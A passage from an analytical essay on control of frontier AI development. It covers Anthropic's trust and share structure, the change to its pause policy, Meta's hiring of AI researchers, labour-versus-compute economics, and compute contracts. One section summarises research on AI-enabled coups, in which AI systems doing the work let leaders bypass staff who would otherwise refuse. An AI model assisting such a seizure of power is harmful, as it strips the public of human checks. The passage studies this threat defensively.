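That rule may have ended with the listing. loops found no provision in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust. The company could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes consented. loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained a way to dissolve the trust and expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing.

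After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Class E shares, which let employees vote on certain protections, seem to exist partly for this purpose. The exact percentage required is uncertain and may no longer be 85%.

The founders' position can still be worked out for a range of thresholds, on the assumption that removal takes a given percentage of the general vote. Let T be that percentage. Without the founders, everyone else has 49.9%, so the founders can block removal whenever T is higher than that. To bring removal about, the founders need

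(T − 50.1) ÷ 49.9

of all the other votes.

| Votes required (T) | Can the founders block removal? | Share of other votes the founders need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple majority | Yes | None |
| Two-thirds | Yes | 33% |
| 75% | Yes | 50% |
| 85% | Yes | 70% |

The founders' own Class A shares make their task somewhat easier. If they held 15% of that class (an invented figure), they would start with 57.6% of the votes and would need about 65% of the rest to reach 85%. But they can use the special share to block removal only if a majority of them agree. If they were deadlocked, its votes would follow the Class A vote, and 85% of the Class A votes would be enough to pass the motion.

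This calculation won't apply if the rule requires separate votes by class, as Mowshowitz's reading suggests it might. A majority of the founders and the required share of employee votes would then be enough, and public investors would have no say. Fried and Reiter treated Anthropic as a company whose investors could remove its mission guardians, but that power seems to have passed largely to the founders and staff at the listing.

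Mowshowitz reports that Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that each employee has pledged to charity. Someone who has given away most of her stake has less to gain personally from a high share price, so she may be less inclined to remove a trust that stands in the way of profit. This looks like an answer to the problem of superstakeholders, but only a partial one, because the charities she supports would also be richer if the price rose.

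Under Delaware law, directors normally have to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. If removing the trust's powers took such an amendment, the trust's four directors could refuse to propose it. A removal clause inside the trust agreement might avoid that step.

If the trustees wanted to stop the release of a model and the founders didn't, the trust could replace any of its directors who disagreed, and the board could order a halt. The founders could then ask employees to help them strip the trust of its powers. OpenAI's staff overcame their board in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's staff may be able to do the same by voting, which would demand much less of them.

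### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the original version that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses (*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*).

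The written policy implied a pause, but no clause explicitly promised one. Anthropic also said in its announcement that rapid iteration and course correction would almost certainly be necessary (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

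The new condition rarely allows for a pause in a close race. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another and each follows Anthropic's rule. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three think their safeguards are inadequate. If one pulls a year ahead, it can stop for six months and still be first. Anthropic's restraint now depends on its competitors, whereas the old policy was meant to work whatever they did.

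A defender of the change could say that a pause by the second or third company in a race achieves little because the leader carries on. Anthropic would lose customers and influence over regulation, and the dangerous model would arrive anyway. The argument is reasonable, but any company that isn't far ahead can use it, and each company is the best-informed judge of its own lead.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 warns investors that the company may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if this lowers the share price in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes another warning from the prospectus, that decisions under the company's unusual structure may conflict with shareholders' "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Such warnings help protect a company against lawsuits from disappointed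 shareholders, and they allow Anthropic to slow down without committing it to do so.

As Mowshowitz reads the document, the only step Anthropic will take alone on the pace of the field is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and anything further has to apply across the industry. He identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using each generation of AI to help build a better one. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

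Both positions follow from the same view of competition. If rivals are about to automate their own research, a company that holds back could fall behind very quickly, and an agreement among all of them becomes more valuable. But an investor who buys shares because of this plan is paying for faster progress. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be partly because it was written for investors.

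### Protection from investors, and from anyone else

One argument that the structure protects the mission is that it blocks the kind of takeover that causes amoral drift in Hart and Zingales' theory. No bidder can buy a majority of Anthropic's general votes while the special share exists, or buy the trust's right to elect four directors. According to CNBC, as relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that unwanted mergers and attempts by shareholders to remove directors will be harder. The founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, so they have less to gain from putting profit first than most people in their position.

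Going public also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, the 2% stake that Delaware normally requires would cost $30 billion, but in a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough. A charity, a pension fund or one of the foreign governments Bostrom had in mind could afford that, although winning would still be difficult.

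Critics can point out that every protection against investors also protects the founders from correction. The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that their interests may differ from those of other shareholders. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the exchange's rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors (The Standard).

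Technology companies have long given founders extra votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those of such companies and of the *New York Times*. Founder control has not always helped the public. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. Shareholders who wanted more caution than its founder did had raised the issue at annual meetings, but Meta resisted them for years and they could not outvote him.

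Anthropic's arrangement is less personal than Meta's, since it takes four of the seven founders to direct the special share. But the founders have worked together for years and have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so they may seldom disagree about anything important. The trust is the more independent check, but its strength depends on how willing its members are to use it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not like an AI safety body.

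Both arguments assume that whoever controls Anthropic can choose its pace. The change to its scaling policy in February 2026 is some evidence against that. Anthropic made the change nine months before the listing, when it had no public shareholders and plenty of money, and its founders had always said that safety was the reason it existed. No investor is known to have demanded the change. Competition seems the most likely cause, and neither a special share nor a trust can stop rivals from releasing new models.

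The founders may also have changed their minds about whether pausing alone does any good. People who change their policy because of competition have still made a choice, and others might have chosen differently. The view that markets and states control when AGI is built would be better supported if the founders had tried to keep the old policy and failed.

No public conflict between the trust, the founders and the shareholders has yet tested Anthropic's structure. The company's dispute with the US government in 2026 did not openly divide the people who control it. By the test applied to the other cases, Anthropic therefore offers little evidence about whether the trust, the founders or the shareholders are strongest. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI's experience as a reason not to assume that those with formal power in an AI company hold it in practice.

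### Seven founders and a larger field

Anthropic has made the field less concentrated, because its founders took their knowledge out of OpenAI and built a company of similar rank. Its share structure helps keep it separate. Neither Amazon nor Google can take it over by buying shares, as Google did with DeepMind, although both own data centres that it needs. Within the company, however, the listing made control more concentrated. Four founders who agree can outvote all the public shareholders, even though millions of people can now own shares.

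Selling shares to the public probably brings AGI closer. It gives Anthropic another way to pay for larger models, and its rivals have to raise more money to keep up. The founders and the trust have enough formal control to slow the company down against investors' wishes. But since February 2026, the company's stated policy has been to slow down only from a position of strength or together with everyone else.

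## Meta's hiring campaign of 2025 and the market for AI researchers

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so in 2025 he could spend billions of dollars recruiting AI researchers without winning over other shareholders. Llama 4, the model Meta released that April, had disappointed many developers. Over the summer Zuckerberg hired for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and contacted many candidates himself. The argument that researchers control when AGI is built depends on their scarcity, and he was testing how far money could overcome it.

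### Half a company for one executive

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts*). The price was roughly 100 times what donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) puts Wang's share of the deal, in cash and equity, at more than $5 billion.

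Meta's stake in Scale AI carries no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI* (2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition. Microsoft and Google had made comparable deals in 2024, when they hired the leaders of Inflection and Character.AI and licensed the companies' technology without buying them. Antitrust law seems to have affected how these deals were structured much more than who went to work for which company.

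Scale had also supplied Google and OpenAI, and both reportedly cut back their work with it once a competitor owned nearly half.

### Offers and refusals

Sam Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Lucas Beyer, who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office with two colleagues, wrote that they had received no such bonus and called the claim "fake news". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that only a few senior people had offers of that size, and that the sums combined several kinds of pay. These accounts are mostly compatible, since $100 million in shares spread over several years isn't a signing bonus. Altman also had a reason to portray the people who left as greedy or second-rate.

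The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the offer could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, if he earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. A Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch turned it down but joined Meta in October.

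Zuckerberg released his first list of recruits in a memo of 30 June. It had 11 people, most of them from OpenAI. One was Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the unit's chief scientist. OpenAI told its staff it was reviewing their pay, so even people who ignored Meta's messages may have gained from the campaign. Two researchers who left OpenAI for Meta returned within about a month.

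Tulloch did not stay long either. Albergotti (2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*) reported in September 2026 that he was leaving after less than a year and had waited until Meta launched its Muse family of models. Two weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and then returned to OpenAI (Ina Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

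### What Meta had to show

Meta announced the Muse family of models and an assistant of the same name on 8 September 2026, 15 months after the Scale deal. Albergotti describes them as open source. A month earlier, The Daily AI Digest had summarised reports that Meta was returning to open weights after struggling to keep up with rivals' most advanced models that year.

Meta therefore gained a new team and a new line of models from the campaign, but no clear lead. It is unknown how much worse Meta would have done without it, and 15 months is a short time to assemble a group and train several models. Still, if a small number of researchers carried most of the necessary knowledge in their heads, Meta would probably have caught up faster, given its money and hardware.

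Meta's hiring campaign probably has little effect on when AGI is built, because most of the recruits were already working on frontier models elsewhere. They lost some weeks moving, and Meta gave them more chips. The campaign's effect on the concentration of control depends on whether Meta keeps publishing its best models. If it does, more people can run a capable model, but Zuckerberg alone will still decide whether Meta publishes the next one.

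### Companies that researchers founded

Researchers can also leave to start their own companies, as Sutskever did with Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Murati did with Thinking Machines in early 2025. Investors gave both companies enormous sums before either had much of a product.

| Company | Money raised by mid-2025 | Latest valuation at that time | Reported votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion | $32 billion | Not disclosed |
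| Thinking Machines Lab | About $2 billion | $12 billion | Murati can outvote the rest of the board |

*The Information* reported that Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board equals the votes of all the other directors plus one, and that shares held by the founding team carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. Few founders have ever got such terms, which are good evidence that investors will give up control when they badly want a particular researcher.

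But Murati's votes did not stop her colleagues from leaving. When Meta approached more than a dozen of her employees in the summer of 2025, all of them reportedly refused at first. Tulloch left for Meta that autumn, and Metz returned to OpenAI early in 2026 with another co-founder, Barret Zoph. After Sutskever declined to sell Safe Superintelligence to Meta, Zuckerberg hired its chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross. Investors could not remove Murati or force Sutskever to sell, but a rival could still hire their people, as Microsoft had offered to do with OpenAI's staff in 2023.

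### Shares that are worth more to those who stay

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares to make leaving expensive. The shares normally "vest", or become the employee's property, in stages over about four years.

Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. After one year, a quarter of the shares are hers. If the price has tripled by then, the unvested shares are worth $9 million, and a rival has to offer at least that much to replace what she would lose by leaving. If her employer instead halts training for a year and the price falls by half, the unvested shares are worth $1.5 million, and she is much cheaper to hire away. So a pause that lowers the share price also makes it easier for rivals to hire the company's staff, which gives managers another reason to avoid one.

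Shares in a private company are hard to sell even after they vest, because the company usually decides when staff may sell, how much, and to whom. In a sale OpenAI allowed in October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Employees who expect such a sale have good reason to stay for it and to avoid a public fight beforehand. Afterwards they may be more independent, because someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign over a principle or start a company.

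The terms can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away departing employees' vested shares if they did not sign a promise never to disparage the company. It dropped the threat after journalists exposed it.

Once their shares vest, Meta employees can sell them on the stock market, and the share price depends largely on advertising. So a Meta researcher who favours a slower release risks less of her own wealth than a researcher at OpenAI does.

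### Whether moves spread knowledge or gather it

California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can quit and immediately join a rival. She can't legally take documents, but she knows which experiments failed. This movement should make the leading companies more alike, and their models do perform similarly. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a rating based on human votes. The leader, at 1,503 points, would win about 53% of votes against the fourth, at 1,481. DeepSeek was sixth at 1,424, which implies that people would prefer its answers to the leader's about 39% of the time.

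The movement of researchers between companies is only one possible reason for this convergence. Companies also read the same papers, buy the same chips and learn from each other's products. DeepSeek came close to matching American frontier companies without hiring many of their people.

The well-known moves of 2025 and 2026 were mostly from small companies to ones with far more compute, as when Gross and Tulloch went to Meta. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found a different pattern in a larger group of engineers. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. For every engineer who left Anthropic for DeepMind, nearly 11 left DeepMind for Anthropic, although DeepMind's parent owned much more hardware. The figures predate Meta's campaign, but they suggest that researchers don't choose employers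 for compute or pay alone. Anthropic had enough compute for serious work, and its mission and culture may also have attracted people.

When researchers change jobs, they appear to spread knowledge among the perhaps half a dozen companies that can afford to use it, and to leave the companies that can't with fewer people. Being free to leave gives a researcher a good deal of power over her employer, but she has very little influence on how many employers there are.

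### What a walkout would cost

A simple formula helps to show how much damage departing staff could do. Let L be the amount of research labour a company has and C its compute. Economists often write output as

research output = L^a × C^(1−a)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. This is called a Cobb–Douglas function, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used it for scientists and compute.

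If 10% of staff leave, L falls to 0.9 of its old level. Output then falls by about 4% if a = 0.4 (0.9^0.4 ≈ 0.96), but by only about 1% if a = 0.1.

Spending gives a rough idea of a, because a company that divides its budget to get the most research for its money will spend the fraction a on labour. Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, including the value of their shares, which would put a near 0.4. *The Information* later reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, and that share-based pay for all its staff came to about $2.5 billion. These figures are harder to interpret, because the $2.5 billion includes pay for people who do no research and excludes cash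 salaries. Labour probably remained a large expense, but compute budgets have since grown very quickly, and a share nearer 0.1 is possible.

The formula's biggest fault is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. If the 10% who leave include the only people who know how to keep a very large training run from failing, output could fall to nearly nothing for months. The formula also leaves out the matching gain to a competitor that hires the people who leave. And it gives implausible answers for large losses. With a = 0.1, it implies that OpenAI would have kept 79% of its research output if the 91% of employees who signed the letter of November 2023 had left.

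### Whether compute can replace researchers

The Cobb–Douglas form also assumes that compute and labour replace each other moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), of exactly 1. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company short of one can make do with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how research compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In their first model σ is 2.58, so a 1% rise in relative wages goes with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

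In the second model, useful experiments have to be near the size of the latest models, so each one became more expensive as models grew, even though chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu do not know which model is right. They have only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and their staff counts include people who do no research. They also assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they warn could badly distort the estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went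 to experiments, so the assumed ratio looks doubtful.

Their two answers imply very different amounts of power for staff. The table shows how much output an invented company would lose if 10% of its staff left, with labour and compute given equal weight.

| | A tenth of the compute | Starting compute | Ten times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.0% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
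| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5% |

New data centres weaken researchers' bargaining power if compute and researchers are substitutes, and strengthen it if they are complements. If they are complements, researchers have the most leverage at companies that have more chips than they know how to use well. Meta looked like such a company in 2025. Its offers fit the complements case better, since paying hundreds of millions of dollars for one person makes little sense if more chips would do the job. But the offers reflect only one company's judgement, and Meta may have overpaid.

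### When AI does the research

All this assumes that people do the work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for human labour has protected the public from the leaders of powerful organisations, because the people who carry out a leader's plans can refuse, leak or resign. If AI systems can do the work, a leader no longer needs those people's consent. The three worry mainly about seizures of state power, and they expect the danger to be greatest where a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, as the heads of an AI company might. They want companies to train models to refuse to help with such seizures.

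The same reasoning applies to a staff protest at a frontier company, which managers can ignore more easily as AI does more of the work.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI research is now done by AI. Its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, but it does not work without people in any measured area. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

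Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The share of tasks Claude leads is also a poor guide to how much a strike would hurt, because the remaining 74% may include all the hard ones.

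Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's employee survey showed little, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

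METR later got much better access, working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. In November 2026 it estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that most of the gain came from AI itself. Anthropic had said in August that its research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR thought the company's public report understated the acceleration. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

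The same a as in the walkout example determines how much AI assistance speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's claim that staff would have to become roughly 40 times as productive for overall progress to double. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that about five times would be enough. In the simple formula, Anthropic's claim corresponds to a = 0.19 and Redwood's guess to a = 0.43. If Anthropic is right, the number of staff and their speed both matter less to progress than Redwood's guess implies. The formula fits this case only loosely, because one person working five times faster may achieve more than five people working at normal speed.

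### The people who are still needed

Automation could also make the remaining experts harder to replace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does 80% of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes only five times faster. A reviewer who takes one day off then delays as much work as five days off used to.

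Economic models of automated research allow for the same effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of human labour could hold back progress if AI agents help with some parts of research but not others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability. Greater efficiency lets the same compute do more of the tasks AI can already do, which leaves the human tasks as the scarce part and gives reviewers more leverage. Reviewers lose leverage when greater capability reduces the number of tasks that only people can do.

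METR's findings suggest that AI capability is catching up. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI keeps catching up, the remaining experts could have great leverage for a year or two and then lose it, so those who intend to use it would have to act before they are sure they need to.

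Even during that period, fewer people would hold power. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. A hundred people can agree on a refusal much more easily than 10,000 can, but a chief executive can also choose a hundred people for their loyalty and pay each of them a fortune. The staff letter of July 2026 had 1,200 signatories, 12 times the entire staff of such a company.

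## The computing contracts of 2025 and 2026 and the race between companies

If AI takes over most AI research, a frontier company will need fewer people and many more machines. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had already signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is more than six times all the capital it had raised by then.

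### Who pays for the machines

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can pay for data centres largely out of profits from advertising, shopping and software. In early 2025 Amazon planned about $100 billion of capital spending for the year, Microsoft about $80 billion for its financial year, Alphabet about $75 billion and Meta $60 billion to $65 billion. Their budgets have grown since.

OpenAI has no older business to fund its spending. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected its annual revenue to pass $20 billion. Some of those commitments were preliminary agreements, so the total partly reflected OpenAI's ambitions.

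Anthropic's figures are firmer because it had to disclose them to investors. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, more than Meta planned to spend in all of 2025. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

Earlier reports gave lower totals than Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion. Reuters reported at least $518 billion from a confidential draft of the prospectus, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion by adding fixed minimums, upper limits and estimates (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). Anthropic's figure leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may pay under deals with no fixed amount, as Augment points out. Including those payments would bring the total above $1 trillion.

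In the first half of 2026, Anthropic put at least 66% of its compute spending into training, research and internal use, and at most 27% into serving customers, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If that split continues, the contracts are mainly a bet on future models.

### When a supplier is also an investor

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less (Mint's *Explained*).

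Critics call such deals circular. For example, a cloud company might buy $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which then spends all the money on the cloud company's services. The cloud company spends $6 billion on chips, power and staff to provide those services.

| Step | Cloud company's cash | AI company's cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company buys shares | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
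| AI company pays for compute | +$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Cloud company pays its own costs | −$6 billion | None |
| Result | −$6 billion | $0 |

The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has bought shares with compute that cost it $6 billion. It loses that $6 billion if the AI company fails, but the shares could be worth many times as much if the company succeeds.

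The real contracts are much less circular than this. Even if every dollar of Amazon's $13 billion came back to it, Anthropic would need $97 billion from elsewhere to meet its minimum. Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity. The full loan and the optional $20 billion would still leave a gap of $62 billion, and Anthropic would have to repay the loan.

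Seven other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic alongside its stock market listing. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip maker TSMC $500 million (Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*). The $26 billion is about 3% of what Anthropic has committed to spend, or between four and five months of payments at the coming year's rate. Customers, lenders and ordinary investors have to supply the rest.

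Suppliers also arrange credit. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) reports that in October a group of banks and investors announced a separate $63 billion financing structure that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

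These ties give suppliers a strong interest in Anthropic's share price. Amazon holds notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that these shares are worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price of $83. That is more than the total minimum Anthropic will pay Amazon over ten years, most of which will go on Amazon's costs. Amazon might therefore forgive a late payment to keep Anthropic healthy, but it would dislike a pause that halved the share price.

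Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models and compete with them (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the three companies' clouds. Each could therefore hurt Anthropic as a sales channel as well as a supplier.

Outsiders can't easily trace all these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties, only four of which both sides disclosed by name. For instance, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus.

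### Which contracts allow an exit

Anthropic can get out of some contracts much more easily than others. The table uses the terms that Tom's Hardware collected, except for the Google minimum, which is a newer figure from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
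| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After a breach or missed targets |
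| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | After a breach or missed targets; either side can end most of it if Lambda cannot lease a site in time |

SpaceX is an unusual supplier because Elon Musk, who lost the fight over OpenAI in 2017, controls it, and its AI division competes with Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Later agreements will raise the payment to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026 (Hindustan Times).

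Giving notice to end the whole arrangement would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion, which is cheap by the standard of the other contracts. But the exit was included for Musk's benefit. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the capacity in April and May 2027. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are still conditional or open to termination, often because a supplier has yet to find money, a site or a permit. Nearly all the payments on those commitments fall after September 2027, which means much of the replacement capacity would arrive too late.

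SpaceX, a competitor, can therefore slow Anthropic down at three months' notice without holding any voting shares in it. SpaceX would lose revenue by doing so. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Under the incomplete-contract theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, the threat is most credible if SpaceX can use the chips itself or rent them to someone else at a similar price.

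### What fixed payments do to a pause

A company has more to lose from slowing down if it must pay for compute even if it doesn't use it. A hypothetical company has revenue of $100 billion a year and spends $60 billion of it on compute and $20 billion on other costs. It delays its next model, and 30% of its customers move to a rival.

| | Before the delay | After, if compute falls with sales | After, if compute is fixed |
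| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Compute | $60 billion | $42 billion | $60 billion |
| Other costs | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit | $20 billion | $8 billion | −$10 billion |

The same loss of customers costs it $12 billion of profit in one case and $30 billion in the other.

Anthropic's computing contracts resemble the fixed case, but its customers are less tightly bound. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year deals with fixed minimums, which would make a delay less dangerous for the company.

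A company that paused training could still use its chips, though. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so if it stopped training for three months, it could in principle use the freed chips to serve them, and its revenue might even rise for a while. The pause would start to hurt the company when a rival released a clearly better model. A short pause may therefore cost fairly little, while a long one could ruin a company that paused alone. If rivals joined a long pause, the cost would fall somewhere in between.

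For now, Anthropic could also afford to pause. At the end of September 2026 it had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, or 2.1 times the coming year's payments. Based on the totals it has disclosed, payments after that year rise to an average of roughly $116 billion a year up to 2030. Unless its revenue grows at least as fast, the same pause will be harder to pay for in 2029 than it would have been in 2026.

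These payments don't explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It did so in February 2026 and signed its current deals with Google, Amazon and SpaceX later, between March and October. Its managers may well have expected to sign similar deals, but then the contracts would be as much a result of the decision to keep up with rivals as a cause of it.

### Why high fixed costs favour a few companies

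Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra find fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. They worry mainly that the market may tip towards one provider, and that companies that own several stages of production, such as clouds and models, may use one stage to shut out rivals at another.

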